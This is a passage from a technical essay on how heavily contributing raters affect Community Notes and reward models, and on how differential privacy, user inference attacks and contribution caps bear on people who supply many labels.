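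A strong political motive does not necessarily lower the quality of someone's contributions. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research in which strongly motivated people flagged twice as many posts as others, with no notable decline in quality.

### What happened without the most active raters

Because X publishes its algorithm as well as its data, Nudo and colleagues could recalculate which notes would have appeared if the most active raters had never taken part. They did this as follows:

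1. Keep all the notes and the algorithm unchanged.
2. Allow the algorithm to reconsider every note. X normally fixes a note's status after 14 days to save computing time.
3. Delete every rating by the 10 most active raters and recalculate each note's status.
4. Repeat with the top 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 raters.

With all ratings included, 152,565 notes were rated helpful and therefore visible to the public. Without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of these notes (3.0%) lost that status. Another 7,768 notes that the algorithm had classed as unhelpful changed status.

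To compare the results of larger deletions, Nudo and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, the number of notes in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Without the top 10,000 raters, the similarity for unhelpful notes fell to 69%. If the two sets were the same size, this would mean that about 18% of the notes in each, not 31%, were missing from the other.

The preprint describes these 10,000 people as about 0.007% of raters, but 10,000 divided by 1.3 million is 0.0077, or about 0.8%. Its percentages are fractions that were given a percent sign without being multiplied by 100, so the groups look a hundred times smaller than they were. The top ten are about 0.0008% of raters, so the finding about them remains striking.

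The larger problem is that Nudo and colleagues describe no control test in which they deleted the same number of ratings at random. The ten most active raters must have given tens of thousands of ratings between them, and deleting that many ratings from anyone could change the status of notes close to the threshold. If random deletion also removed about 4,600 notes from public view, the heavy raters' effect would come from the number of ratings they gave and have little to do with their politics. If it removed far fewer, that would be good reason to think that who gave the ratings mattered as well. Deleting ten random raters would not be a sufficient control, because they would account for only about 1,400 ratings.

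Influence through volume still matters to the debate about caps, because ten people's participation decided whether thousands of notes were visible, whatever their politics. But this does not mean that a cap would have improved the notes. A note can lose its helpful status because a biased supporter has gone or because too few ratings from careful people remain, and the experiment did not check which notes were accurate. It also deleted each heavy rater's entire record, while a cap would keep part of it. Nudo and colleagues suggest future research on capping or down-weighting the most active users.

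In work that Mohammadi and colleagues review, Truong and colleagues ran the algorithm on more than 15,000 artificial datasets and found that even a small fraction of low-quality raters could prevent helpful notes from appearing. Weighting raters by quality might therefore help as much as a cap.

### Whether heavy raters change a reward model

The results for Community Notes may not apply to reward models. A note is either public or not, so a small change in ratings can reverse its status. A reward model produces a continuous score and learns from comparisons across many prompts, so removing a few labels will usually change each score only slightly. But the bridging algorithm requires agreement between opposing groups, which should make it harder for a one-sided group to decide a note's status. The usual Bradley–Terry loss has no such requirement. It is therefore unclear whether heavy raters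 would influence a reward model more or less than they influence Community Notes.

There is little direct evidence that heavy raters judge chatbot responses differently from other people. Bai and colleagues suspected that workers who had done the task many times drifted toward more esoteric conversations, partly because the researchers discouraged repetition. In MultiPref, heavy raters may be more reliable than people who labelled little.

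Nakano and colleagues asked all their labelers to complete about 100 comparisons that the researchers had also judged. The labelers agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. Shared comparisons like these could show whether the top five contractors had unusual tastes, but the two averages combine all the labelers.

While developing InstructGPT, OpenAI tested whether its reward models depended on who labeled the data. It divided its labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by labelers in the groups they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by labelers in the remaining group. Most of what the models learned therefore applied to new people, but a small part seems to have been specific to the people who supplied the labels. The test did not separate heavy raters from the others,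 so it does not show whether they accounted for the difference.

An experiment by Kaufmann and colleagues supports the same conclusion. To see how reward models improved with more data, they built training sets of different sizes by adding one MultiPref rater's labels after another, in random order. With ordinary Bradley–Terry training and two passes through the data, a model trained on a tenth of the labels matched the majority's choice on 71.8% of test comparisons, compared with 74.2% for a model trained on the full set. A model trained on a small group of raters thus predicted the majority's choices nearly as well as one trained on all of them. The score on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, rose much more, from 29.9% to 51.1%, but the larger training set had more labels as well as more raters, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

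A rater's taste also can't affect a model without suitable comparisons. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested an extreme case while studying a different problem. They had an automated judge relabel PRISM so that every choice favoured a single value, such as traditional over secular, as if one rater with one consistent taste had supplied all the labels. They then trained chatbots on those labels by several methods and checked how often the trained chatbots expressed the value more strongly than the originals did.

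With PRISM's original responses, the fine-tuned chatbots won these comparisons about half the time, no better than chance. The responses to each prompt were too similar for the judge's preference to make much difference. When the researchers instead asked one model to write four deliberately varied responses to each prompt, the chatbots won 70% to 90% of the time.

Heavy raters may therefore have less influence than their share of the labels suggests, at least on values that the available responses rarely express. This reasoning does not apply to length or tone, on which responses often differ. Zhang, Milli and colleagues recommend more varied responses so that models can learn from a wider range of people, but that variety would also give each heavy rater more opportunity to shape the result. Their own dataset uses varied responses but appears to spread the labels fairly evenly among raters.

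None of these experiments measures how limiting heavy raters in the training data affects a reward model. A direct test would train one model on all the labels, another after capping the heavy raters, and a third after dropping the same number of labels at random. If the capped model ranked new responses differently from both of the others, the heavy raters' preferences, and not just the amount of data they supplied, would have changed the result. Anthropic's early dataset would be a natural choice because so few people supplied most of it, but the public version does not link comparisons to individual annotators. PRISM and Community Alignment provide that link but seem to have few heavy raters. MultiPref may be the best available compromise, since it identifies its raters and they did not all label the same amount.

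## What a per-label guarantee is worth for a rater with many labels

A per-label guarantee protects a single choice, but the 20 most prolific workers who contributed to Anthropic's early dataset may each have made thousands. Group privacy is the rule for calculating how much protection such a guarantee would give each of these workers.

### Changing one label at a time

Suppose that training is (ε, δ)-differentially private for single labels, and that one rater supplied k of them. Let D₀ be the real dataset and Dₖ the same dataset with all k labels changed. We can get from one to the other through a chain of datasets, D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on, changing one label each time. The guarantee applies to every link, so for any set S of possible outcomes the first two links give

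Pr[A(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] + δ ≤ e^(2ε) Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε)δ.

After k links, this becomes

Pr[A(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) Pr[A(Dₖ) ∈ S] + δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

The rater's ε is therefore k times the ε of one label, and δ grows exponentially with k. Some textbooks give the looser bound k·e^(kε)·δ, but Vadhan (2017) notes in *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy* that 1/(e^ε − 1) can replace the factor k, which gives almost the same result as the formula above.

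The table assumes a guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001 for each label. The last column gives the highest confidence about the rater's labels that an attacker who starts at 50% could reach, ignoring δ.

| Labels from the rater | Rater's ε | Rater's δ | Attacker's highest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.000001 | 73% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.00009 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.013 | 99.995% |
| 15 | 15 | 1.9 | No limit |
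| 50 | 50 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | No limit |

Once δ reaches 1, every algorithm satisfies the inequality, including one that publishes the whole dataset. With ε = 1, δ reaches 1 at the 15th label. Even starting with δ = 0 would barely protect a rater with 50 labels, because the factor e^50 is about 5 × 10²¹. An attacker who gave a guess about the rater a one-in-a-billion chance of being right could still become almost certain of it.

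These are worst-case limits, but randomized response comes close to them. Suppose an attacker sees a rater's recorded labels and wants to know whether that person always prefers long answers or always prefers short ones. At ε = 1, a guess based on a single recorded label is wrong 27% of the time, while a guess based on the majority of 50 labels is wrong about once in 7,000 cases. An attacker who sees only the trained model will usually learn less, because training mixes this rater's labels with everyone else's.

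### Dividing a fixed budget among the labels

A developer can also run the calculation backwards, by fixing the total for each rater and dividing it among the labels. Zhang and colleagues analyse randomized response in this form. If a rater supplies m labels and the total is to be ε, each label gets ε/m, so the program flips it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(ε/m)).

The table uses a total of ε = 3. As before, it measures information by the precision of an estimate when opinion is evenly split.

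| Labels from the rater | ε per label | Choices flipped | Recorded labels worth one true label | Combined worth of the rater's labels, in true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.7% | 1.2 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 18.2% | 2.5 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 35.4% | 12 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 42.6% | 45 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 48.5% | 1,112 | 0.045 |

With 50 labels, the program is close to tossing a coin for each one, and all 50 together give the developer less information than one lightly protected label would. Dividing the budget by m makes each label's signal about m times weaker and its information about m² times smaller, so the m labels together carry only about 1/m as much information as one label with the whole budget. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is the opposite of what one would expect from more data, and prove that the bound on a reward model's error grows with the square root of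 m.

Allowing a small δ lets each label have a slightly larger ε, because 50 independent flips are very unlikely to produce the most revealing outcome. If δ is one in a million, each of the 50 labels can have an ε of about 0.095 instead of 0.06. The program then flips 47.6% of choices, and the rater's labels are together worth about 0.11 of a true label.

Randomized response can give a per-rater guarantee only if the developer caps the number of labels each rater may give, because the developer has to set the flip rate before recording the first label. A rater with a cap of 50 who stops after five has had those five labels scrambled almost completely for no benefit. Once a rater reaches the cap, the developer has to refuse further labels or break the guarantee, so the developer still has to count each rater's labels.

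### Why random batches help

DP-SGD gives a rater a stronger guarantee than the group privacy formula implies, because it uses a random batch of labels at each training step. As Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms*, a batch that includes each label with probability q will contain, on average, qm of a rater's m labels. The formula doesn't account for this sampling, since it has to hold for any training method with the same per-label guarantee and for the worst combination of k changes.

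A better calculation uses the details of the method. Suppose an attacker knows everyone else's labels and can subtract their gradients from the noisy sum at each step. The noise remains, shifted by the rater's clipped gradients if the rater took part. The shift is longest when those gradients all point the same way, with length X × C, where X is the number of the rater's labels in the batch and C is the clipping limit.

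The attacker therefore has to distinguish one bell curve, centred on 0, from a mixture of bell curves centred on 0, C, 2C and so on. The probabilities of the different values of X give the weights in the mixture. For a rater with 50 labels and a sampling probability of 1%, they are as follows:

| The rater's labels in the batch | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5% |
| 1 | 30.6% |
| 2 | 7.6% |
| 3 or more | 1.4% |

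In most steps the attacker learns nothing about this rater, and a shift of 50C almost never happens. Choquette-Choo, Ganesh and colleagues (2023) introduced this mixture-of-Gaussians analysis in *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms*, originally for a different kind of private training. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, worked it out in full for groups of labels:

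1. For one training step, find the distribution of the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of how much more likely the observed result is under one alternative than under the other.
2. Combine this distribution with itself once for every step, since the losses add up over training.
3. Choose δ and read off the smallest ε that the combined distribution allows.

Ganesh compared this with the generic rule for 2,000 training steps, a sampling probability of 1% and δ = 10⁻⁶. ε grew exponentially with the number of labels under the generic rule, but almost in proportion to it under the new calculation, even where ε reached about 50. For k labels, the generic rule multiplies ε only by k, but it also multiplies δ by roughly e^(kε), so the developer has to start from a far smaller δ for one label. In DP-SGD, a smaller δ means a larger ε, which inflates δ further. In one setting, Google's TensorFlow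 Privacy software returned an infinite ε for any group of nine or more labels, because the required δ was too small for it to handle numerically.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues found a similar improvement with another measure of privacy loss, Rényi divergence. The usual conversion rounds the group size up to a power of two and triples the loss for each doubling, so 50 labels count as 64 and the loss is multiplied by 3⁶, or 729. Their analysis reduced the noise by more than a factor of ten in several practical settings.

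### What the better calculation rescues

It does not make a guarantee of ε = 1 per label adequate for someone who gives 50 labels. That person's ε still grows in proportion to the number of labels, to about 50. It also does not improve the guarantee of ordinary randomized response, which records every label and uses no random batches.

Example-level sampling, a method described by Charles and colleagues, combines a contribution cap with per-label clipping. Under the generic rule, ε grew so fast with the cap that earlier researchers expected the method to do worse than clipping each rater's average. Charles and colleagues showed that much of this apparent disadvantage came from loose accounting, which a tighter rule corrects. Chua and colleagues used the generic rule in an early version of their experiments, then replaced it with the tighter one.

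A cap on the number of labels per rater remains essential. If one rater supplies 550 labels, the developer has to either add enough noise to hide all of them or accept that this rater's ε is roughly 11 times that of a rater with 50.

The published per-label figures alone are not enough to work out how well a rater with many labels is protected. According to *Optimal group privacy for dp-sgd* (Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2025), two training runs with the same ε and δ for single examples can give groups very different protection if they use different sampling rates and amounts of noise. A developer who wants outsiders to be able to check a rater's protection should therefore also publish the sampling rate, the noise, the number of steps and the largest number of labels from any one person.

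The calculation assumes that each label enters each batch independently, but most training software shuffles the data and takes batches of a fixed size in order. Charles and colleagues did this too, for efficiency, and warn that shuffling can give weaker privacy than the calculation implies. They consider using the calculation with shuffled data acceptable for comparing methods, but not for reporting a guarantee on sensitive data. Ganesh also analysed batches of a fixed size drawn afresh at random. In such a batch, each additional label from the rater replaces somebody else's, so the gradient sum can change by 2C instead of C, and the developer needs about twice the noise for the same ε.

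The calculation also assumes that the attacker sees the model after every step, whereas developers usually release only the final one. Choquette-Choo, Ganesh and colleagues give a simple example, with losses that are linear in the model's parameters, in which considering only the final model lowers ε from 0.806 to 0.291. Ganesh conjectures that there is little or no such reduction for neural networks in general.

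### Testing whether a model reveals who took part

All these figures are upper limits on what an attacker could learn. In *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) measured what an attacker does learn from one simple attack. They fine-tuned open GPT-Neo language models on text from many people, then tested whether the attack could identify whose text they had used. The models had 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

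The attacker does not need any of the training text, only a few other documents by the same person and access to the probabilities that the model gives to a text. The attack works as follows:

1. For each document, take the logarithm of its probability under the fine-tuned model and subtract the logarithm of its probability under a reference model, such as the original GPT-Neo.
2. Average the differences over the person's documents.
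3. If the average exceeds a threshold, conclude that the person's data was in the training set.

Subtracting the reference model's score matters because bland text is easy to predict no matter who wrote it. The researchers reported success as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen participant scores higher than a randomly chosen non-participant, which is 50% for guessing.

| | "Users" | Documents | Median per user | Most from one user | AUROC |
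|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 136 senders | 91,000 | 279 | 4,280 | 88% |
| CC News | 2,839 websites | 660,000 | 87 | 24,480 | 66% |
| Reddit comments | 5,194 accounts | 1,002,000 | 144 | 1,921 | 56% |

These results are for the smaller model. The larger model was no easier to attack on CC News, with an AUROC of 65.3% compared with 65.8% for the smaller one. More documents helped the attacker, but one was often enough to do better than chance. On Enron, a single email gave an AUROC of 73.2%.

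Kandpal and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to how much of the data each person supplied and how distinctive their writing was. They also proved a result for an idealised model that reproduces the mixture of its training data perfectly. The average score of a participant is then at most

α × χ²,

where α is the person's share of the data and χ² measures how far their writing differs from everyone else's. A heavy contributor with unusual habits is thus the easiest to detect, and reducing that person's share lowers the ceiling in proportion.

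The researchers next tested defences on artificial users, called canaries. They made each canary by inserting the same short string, like an email signature, into all of a real user's documents. On CC News, a string of only five tokens raised the AUROC from 63% to 69%.

Clipping each document's gradient had no effect on the attack. The canaries' gradients were no larger than other users', so clipping did not affect them more. The attack could detect the canaries because their documents all pushed the model in the same direction, which a limit on each document's gradient does not prevent. Reducing the number of documents per user worked much better. For canaries on CC News with a shared string of ten tokens, the AUROC fell from 77% with 100 training documents per user to almost 50% with five. The trend on Reddit was similar. Kandpal and colleagues caution that such limits are practical only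 where many people supply data, since a small group would have too little left to train on.

Adding noise as well as clipping gave a less clear result. They trained the smaller model on Enron with differential privacy for each email:

| | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 32 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 64.7% | 66.7% | 67.9% | 88.1% |
| Participants detected, 5% false alarms | 11.8% | 10.3% | 10.3% | 27.9% |
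| Participants detected, 1% false alarms | 8.8% | 8.8% | 10.3% | 4.4% |
| Validation loss (lower is better) | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.67 | 2.43 |

The median sender had about 250 emails in training, so by the basic group privacy rule, a guarantee of ε = 2 per email becomes about ε = 500 per person. In theory, ε = 500 gives no protection, yet the attack became much less accurate. A per-label guarantee can evidently protect a rater against a particular attack better than the group privacy bound implies.

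Part of the improvement may come from the private model being worse, since a model that has learned less about everyone also leaks less. After a third of one pass through the data, ordinary training had already reached a lower loss than the private model at ε = 32. A fairer comparison would stop ordinary training at the private model's loss and attack the resulting model.

In the row for 1% false alarms, the percentages match counts out of 68, half of the 136 senders, so the attack found three people without privacy and six or seven with it. That is too few to conclude that the noise harmed anyone, but it does suggest that the attack's average success rate can fall without the most exposed people becoming any safer.

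### Newer attacks and what they leave open

Attackers have since become better at combining evidence from several documents. *Source-balanced Capped Fisher* (Liu, Zou and Zhu, 2026) measures how unusual each document's score is compared with scores from people known not to have taken part. It converts this into a measure of evidence, caps how much any one document can add, and averages the results. Two documents with scores in the top 15% of the comparison group then count for more than one in the top 1% paired with one that is completely ordinary. Without the cap, the pair with the extreme document would count for more.

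They tested this method on the three datasets that Kandpal and colleagues had used and on comments by developers of the Chromium browser, again with the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo. On all four datasets, the method distinguished participants from non-participants better than the other ways of combining scores, including the plain average. It also gives a p-value by ranking the person among a second group of known non-participants. With 59 people in that group, as in three of the datasets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/60, or 1.7%, so stronger evidence that someone participated would require more known non-participants.

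Attacks on single records have improved too. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) look at the places in a text where the model predicts the wrong word, and check whether fine-tuning still raised the probability of the correct one. They conclude that fine-tuned models carry substantially greater privacy risks than researchers had understood. This attack needs the exact record, so a per-label bound does address this kind of leak.

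None of these experiments used preference labels. An attacker could adapt the method by collecting a few comparisons that a person had judged elsewhere and checking whether a reward model predicts those choices better than a reference model does. The attack would probably need many more labels than emails, because an email contains names, signatures and habits of phrasing, while a label is a single choice between two texts, usually written by somebody else. It would work best on raters who gave many labels and have unusual tastes.

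Detecting someone's presence is also different from measuring their influence. A distinctive email signature may make a person easy to detect but hardly change what the model writes for others. A rater who gives many labels and likes long answers could make a reward model favour length and still be hard to identify, because many people who never labelled anything share that taste and would score just as highly in the attack. The fall in AUROC from 77% to near chance is therefore good evidence that limiting a person's documents protects their privacy, but it does not measure how much a cap would change which responses the model prefers.

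## When a cap improves the estimate, and where to set it

If raters disagree with one another, a cap can make an estimate more accurate even though it discards labels, so privacy or fairness need not be the reason for using one. The simplest example is an average. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a long answer to a short one, counting every person equally.

### Differences between raters and noise within them

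Each rater picks the long answer at some long-run rate. These rates vary from person to person around the population average, with variance τ². A single label, 1 for the long answer and 0 for the short one, also varies around the rater's own rate, with variance σ². As an estimate of the population average, the mean of m labels from one rater therefore has variance

τ² + σ²/m.

Extra labels from the same person shrink σ²/m but don't change τ². After collecting 900 labels from one person, a developer knows that person's taste almost exactly but still knows very little about other people's.

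Pooling all M labels gives each rater a share s = m/M. If the raters are independent of one another, the variance of the pooled average is the sum of s²(τ² + σ²/m) over all raters. Since s²/m equals m/M², and the label counts add up to M, this simplifies to

τ²Σs² + σ²/M.

Σs² is one divided by the effective number of raters, so the variance is τ² divided by the effective number of raters, plus σ² divided by the number of labels. A cap increases the effective number of raters but reduces the number of labels, so it lowers the variance only if the first term falls by more than the second rises.

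Suppose one rater supplies 900 labels and 100 others supply one each, with σ² = 0.21. The table compares raters whose rates typically differ from the average by 20 percentage points (τ² = 0.04) with raters who all have the same rate (τ² = 0).

| | Heavy rater's share | Variance, τ² = 0.04 | Variance, τ² = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 90% | 0.0326 | 0.0002 |
| Cap of 100 | 50% | 0.0112 | 0.0011 |
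| Cap of 10 | 9% | 0.0026 | 0.0019 |
| Cap of 4 | 4% | 0.0024 | 0.0020 |
| Cap of 1 | 1% | 0.0025 | 0.0021 |

When raters differ, a cap of 10 discards 89% of the labels and reduces the typical error from 18 percentage points to 5. When they are alike, the same cap raises the typical error from 1.4 points to 4.4. With feedback this concentrated, even mild disagreement justifies a cap. The cap of 10 breaks even when τ² is about 0.002, meaning that raters' rates typically differ from the average by less than 5 points. In the ten-rater example, a cap of 50 breaks even when they typically differ by about 3 points.

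The exact cap matters much less than having one. Any cap from 1 to 10 gives nearly the same variance when τ² = 0.04.

### The best weights

A developer who can weight raters freely does not need to discard anything. If rater i has weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the variance is the sum of wᵢ²(τ² + σ²/mᵢ). At the minimum, moving a little weight from one rater to another must leave the total unchanged, so wᵢ(τ² + σ²/mᵢ) has to be the same for everyone. The best weights are therefore proportional to

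1 / (τ² + σ²/m).

If τ² = 0, a rater's weight is m/σ², so every label should count equally. If τ² is much larger than σ²/m for every rater, the weight is close to 1/τ², so every rater should count nearly equally. Between these cases, the weight rises with the number of labels but levels off, reaching half its maximum at m = σ²/τ².

In the example, that halfway point is at about five labels. The rater with 900 labels should count for 6.2 times as much as a rater with one, and no number of labels could raise that ratio above 6.25. The heavy rater's share is then 5.9% and the variance is 0.00235. A simple cap of 5 gives a variance only 4% higher.

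Cummings, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *Mean Estimation with User-level Privacy under Data Heterogeneity*, start from the same weights. They study yes-or-no data, such as whether someone accepts a keyboard's suggested word, and write the variance of one user's average as

p(1 − p)/k + (1 − 1/k)σₚ²,

where p is the population average, k is the number of data points and σₚ² is the variance between users. This is the same as τ² + σ²/m, because the total variance of a yes-or-no answer, p(1 − p), is τ² + σ². They describe the result as similar to using at most 1/σₚ² data points from each user. That is a rule about orders of magnitude. In the example it would mean a cap of 25, and a variance about 50% higher than with the best weights.

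The developer has to estimate τ² from the data. If raters with 100 labels each have averages that vary with variance 0.0421, then 0.21/100 = 0.0021 of that is random noise, and the remaining 0.04 is disagreement between raters. Cummings and colleagues estimate τ² from a small group of the users with the most data, since their averages contain the least noise. They take a first estimate of p from the tenth of users with the least data, and use everyone else for the final average. With preference labels, the raters also need to have judged similar comparisons, or differences in the material will be mistaken for disagreement between raters.

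All these calculations assume that the amount a person contributes is unrelated to their taste. Cummings and colleagues call this assumption crucial and accept that it will often fail, for instance when people with a wordier style type more. It also seems to fail on Community Notes, given the political lean of the most active raters. Suppose that people who label a lot choose the long answer 70% of the time and everyone else 50%. In the example with 101 raters, the average over people is 50.2%, but the pooled average is 68%, and collecting more labels in the same proportions would not lower the pooled average. The best weights give 51.2%. A cap helps more here than the variance formula suggests, because it reduces a systematic error as well as a random one.

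A reward model estimates many quantities, and the best cap may differ among them. Raters probably agree more about whether a sum is correct than about how friendly an answer should sound, so a cap that improves what the model learns about tone may just waste labels about arithmetic.

### Adding noise for privacy

A per-rater privacy guarantee requires noise large enough to hide the heaviest rater. Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues, in *Smoothly Bounding User Contributions in Differential Privacy*, give the variance for users who are all alike. Adding the τ² term from above, with labels between 0 and 1 and a cap of k that leaves M labels, the total is

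τ²Σs² + σ²/M + 2(k/(εM))².

The last term is the variance of the noise, and k/M is the largest share that any rater can have. At ε = 1, the example looks very different:

| | Variance of the noise | Total, τ² = 0.04 | Total, τ² = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1.62 | 1.65 | 1.62 |
| Cap of 100 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Cap of 10 | 0.0165 | 0.0191 | 0.0184 |
| Cap of 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0027 | 0.0023 |

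Without a cap, the estimate is useless because the noise is too large relative to the range of possible true values, 0 to 1. A tight cap is best even for identical raters, because if all 900 of one rater's labels count, the noise needed to hide them adds more error than the extra labels remove. At ε = 10 the noise variance is a hundredth as large, and the best cap for identical raters rises from 1 to 5 or 6.

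A higher cap is sometimes better. Ponomareva and colleagues note that keeping more than one example per user often helps, because a larger dataset needs less noise for the same guarantee. This applies when many people have several labels each, but in the example, raising the cap from 1 to 10 adds only nine labels, all from the same person.

Epasto and colleagues improve on the cap by limiting each rater's weight, as McMahan and colleagues do. With a limit of 10, someone with 900 labels contributes the average of all 900, weighted as if it were 10 labels. The privacy noise stays the same. In the example with identical raters, this lowers the rest of the variance only from 0.0019 to 0.0017. Epasto and colleagues prove that the variance under the best cap is at most four times the variance under the best weights, and they give cases where the ratio approaches 1.5.

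The gap can be much larger in a regression with several features. Epasto and colleagues study one in which the features are public and only the labels are private, much like preference data with public prompts and responses. In their example, g² users each have g data points about one feature, so the developer would want a cap of g. For the other feature, one user has g data points and g² users have one each, so the developer would want a cap of 1, and no single cap suits both features. The variance is at least 1/(4g³) with a cap and at most 1/g⁴ with the best weights, so the cap's disadvantage grows without limit as g increases. Reward models usually have far more than two features, which is a reason to set separate limits for different kinds of comparison when the data allow it.

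### A rule for the best cap

Amin, Kulesza and colleagues (2019), in *Bounding User Contributions*, derived a simple rule for estimating a total, such as the number of ratings on a website. If user i contributes xᵢ and the cap is T, the expected error is at most

T/ε + Σ max(0, xᵢ − T).

T/ε is the noise, and the sum is the amount the cap cuts off. Raising the cap by one unit adds 1/ε to the noise and recovers one unit from each user still above the cap, so raising it is worthwhile as long as more than 1/ε users exceed it. The best cap is the kth-largest contribution, where k is 1/ε rounded up. This is the tenth-largest contribution at ε = 0.1 and the hundredth-largest at ε = 0.01. The best cap doesn't depend on how much the users above it contribute.

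Under this rule, the right percentile for the cap depends on ε. Amin and colleagues tested this by estimating the total number of ratings in a dataset of 20 million film ratings from 138,000 MovieLens users. Capping at the median or at the 95th percentile worked well for one value of ε and badly for others, while their rule worked well for all of them. With this many users, the rule would choose the median only if ε were about 0.000015, which is far stricter than any guarantee in ordinary use. The median has still worked well as a cap in language-model training, where the aim is different.

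For machine learning, Amin and colleagues analyse a developer who keeps at most τ examples from each user and then trains with differential privacy. (Their τ is a cap, unrelated to the variance τ² above.) If n is the original number of examples and n_τ the number left, the bound on the model's extra error has three parts:

- a bias of at most 2√(1 − n_τ/n), because the capped data no longer resemble the original data
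- a sampling error of the order of √(d/n_τ), leaving out logarithmic factors, where d measures the complexity of the model
- an error from the privacy noise, which for one standard method is of the order of τ²/(n²ε²).

If all users are statistically alike, the cap causes no bias, wherever it is set. Otherwise, the bound on the bias depends on the fraction of data kept, so a cap works best when it affects few users and most of the data come from the others. In simulations at ε = 1, with contributions that followed a power law, the best cap affected only two to eight users.

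The bound on the bias is too loose for a developer to choose a cap from it alone. Losses in this analysis lie between 0 and 1, so the bias can't exceed 1. In the ten-rater example, a cap of 50 keeps half the labels and gives a bound of 1.4, which is above that maximum. To guarantee a bias below 0.2, a developer would have to keep 99% of the data.

Amin and colleagues also argue that more data will not remove the problem. If some people supply a constant fraction of a growing dataset, the developer must either add enough noise to hide that fraction or reduce their contributions until the data look quite different. They suspect that this noise or distortion is unavoidable but leave the question open. Northeastern University's *A Bias-Variance-Privacy Trilemma for Statistical Estimation* proves a related result, that no algorithm for estimating averages can have low bias, low variance and low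 privacy loss all at once for arbitrary distributions. A better clipping method therefore can't avoid this trade-off without some assumption about the data.

Whether a cap introduces bias depends on the aim. Amin and colleagues define the correct answer as one that weights each user in proportion to how much they contribute. As a dataset grows under a fixed cap, the capped data approach an equal weighting of users, which Amin and colleagues treat as bias. A developer who wants each rater to have an equal say would consider the same change a correction.

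### Choosing the cap without revealing anyone

A developer usually chooses a cap by looking at how much people contributed. Amin and colleagues point out in their later paper on practical obstacles that this voids the formal privacy guarantee unless the choice is itself differentially private, even if the developer relied only on general experience of the dataset.

Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, show how a cap computed from the data can leak private information. Suppose the cap is the 83rd percentile of the number of categories per person, and an attacker wants to know whether Alice's data fall in one category, "normal", or also in a second, "embarrassing". The attacker mixes Alice's record with 82 fake ones that have one category and 17 that have two. Alice is then at the 83rd percentile, so a cap of 2 reveals that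 her data fall in both categories. Hiding the cap doesn't help, because the attacker can measure the size of the noise, which depends on the cap.

Google's production system, which Cheu and colleagues describe, avoids this as follows:

1. Set aside a random part of the data.
2. Estimate the 83rd percentile of contributions in that part with a differentially private algorithm.
3. Use the result as the cap for the rest of the data, and add noise to the final counts.

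No record is used in both steps, so choosing the cap does not weaken the guarantee. Cheu and colleagues chose the 83rd percentile because it can be estimated with comparatively little data, not to minimise the final error. The part set aside is large enough that the cap has a 90% chance of falling between the 73rd and 93rd percentiles. The system treats each upload as a separate unit, so it does not yet protect everything a person sends over time.

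Private percentiles can also set limits that change over time. *Click Without Compromise* (Xiao, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses such percentiles to limit how much each user can affect each day's advertising statistics.

*Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (Liu, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) extends the rule of Amin and colleagues from one total to counts in d categories. Each category needs its own noise, so a high cap adds more noise overall than it would for one total. The cap is therefore set at the contribution ranked d/ε from the top, instead of 1/ε. With 20 categories and ε = 1, this is the twentieth-largest contribution. For the simplest kind of noise, Liu, Suresh and colleagues prove that the error is at most twice that of the best possible cap.

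They also developed a method for categories that are not known in advance, such as the words people type. It uses an extra ε of 0.1 to choose the cap. The table gives the total error as a percentage of the total count, with ε = 1 for the counts themselves.

| | Best cap | Privately chosen cap | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, all alike, 100 categories | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.9% | 0.5% |
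| Simulated users who differ, 100 categories | 1.8% | 2.2% | 70% | 17% |
| Tweets, 100 words | 0.8% | 2.9% | 60% | 27% |
| Tweets, 1,000 words | 12.5% | 14.8% | 59% | 27% |

A cap at the median does little harm when everyone contributes a similar amount, but it removes most of the count when contributions are unequal. These experiments estimate totals, so every label above the cap counts as a loss. They are strong evidence against using a median cap to measure how often something happens, but not against using one to estimate what the average person prefers.

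### Shrinking values instead of dropping them

Rameshwar and Tandon (2025), in *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation*, looked for the method that does best on the worst possible dataset. They considered dropping values, narrowing their range, and combinations of the two. The best choice keeps every value but pulls those of heavy users toward the middle of the range. For a single quantity between 0 and 1, the threshold T is the number of values from the user ranked 2/ε from the top, rounded up. If a user has m values and m is greater than T, the method clips each of them to the interval

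from ½ − T/(2m) to ½ + T/(2m).

The width of the interval is T/m, so the user's m values together can change the sum by at most T.

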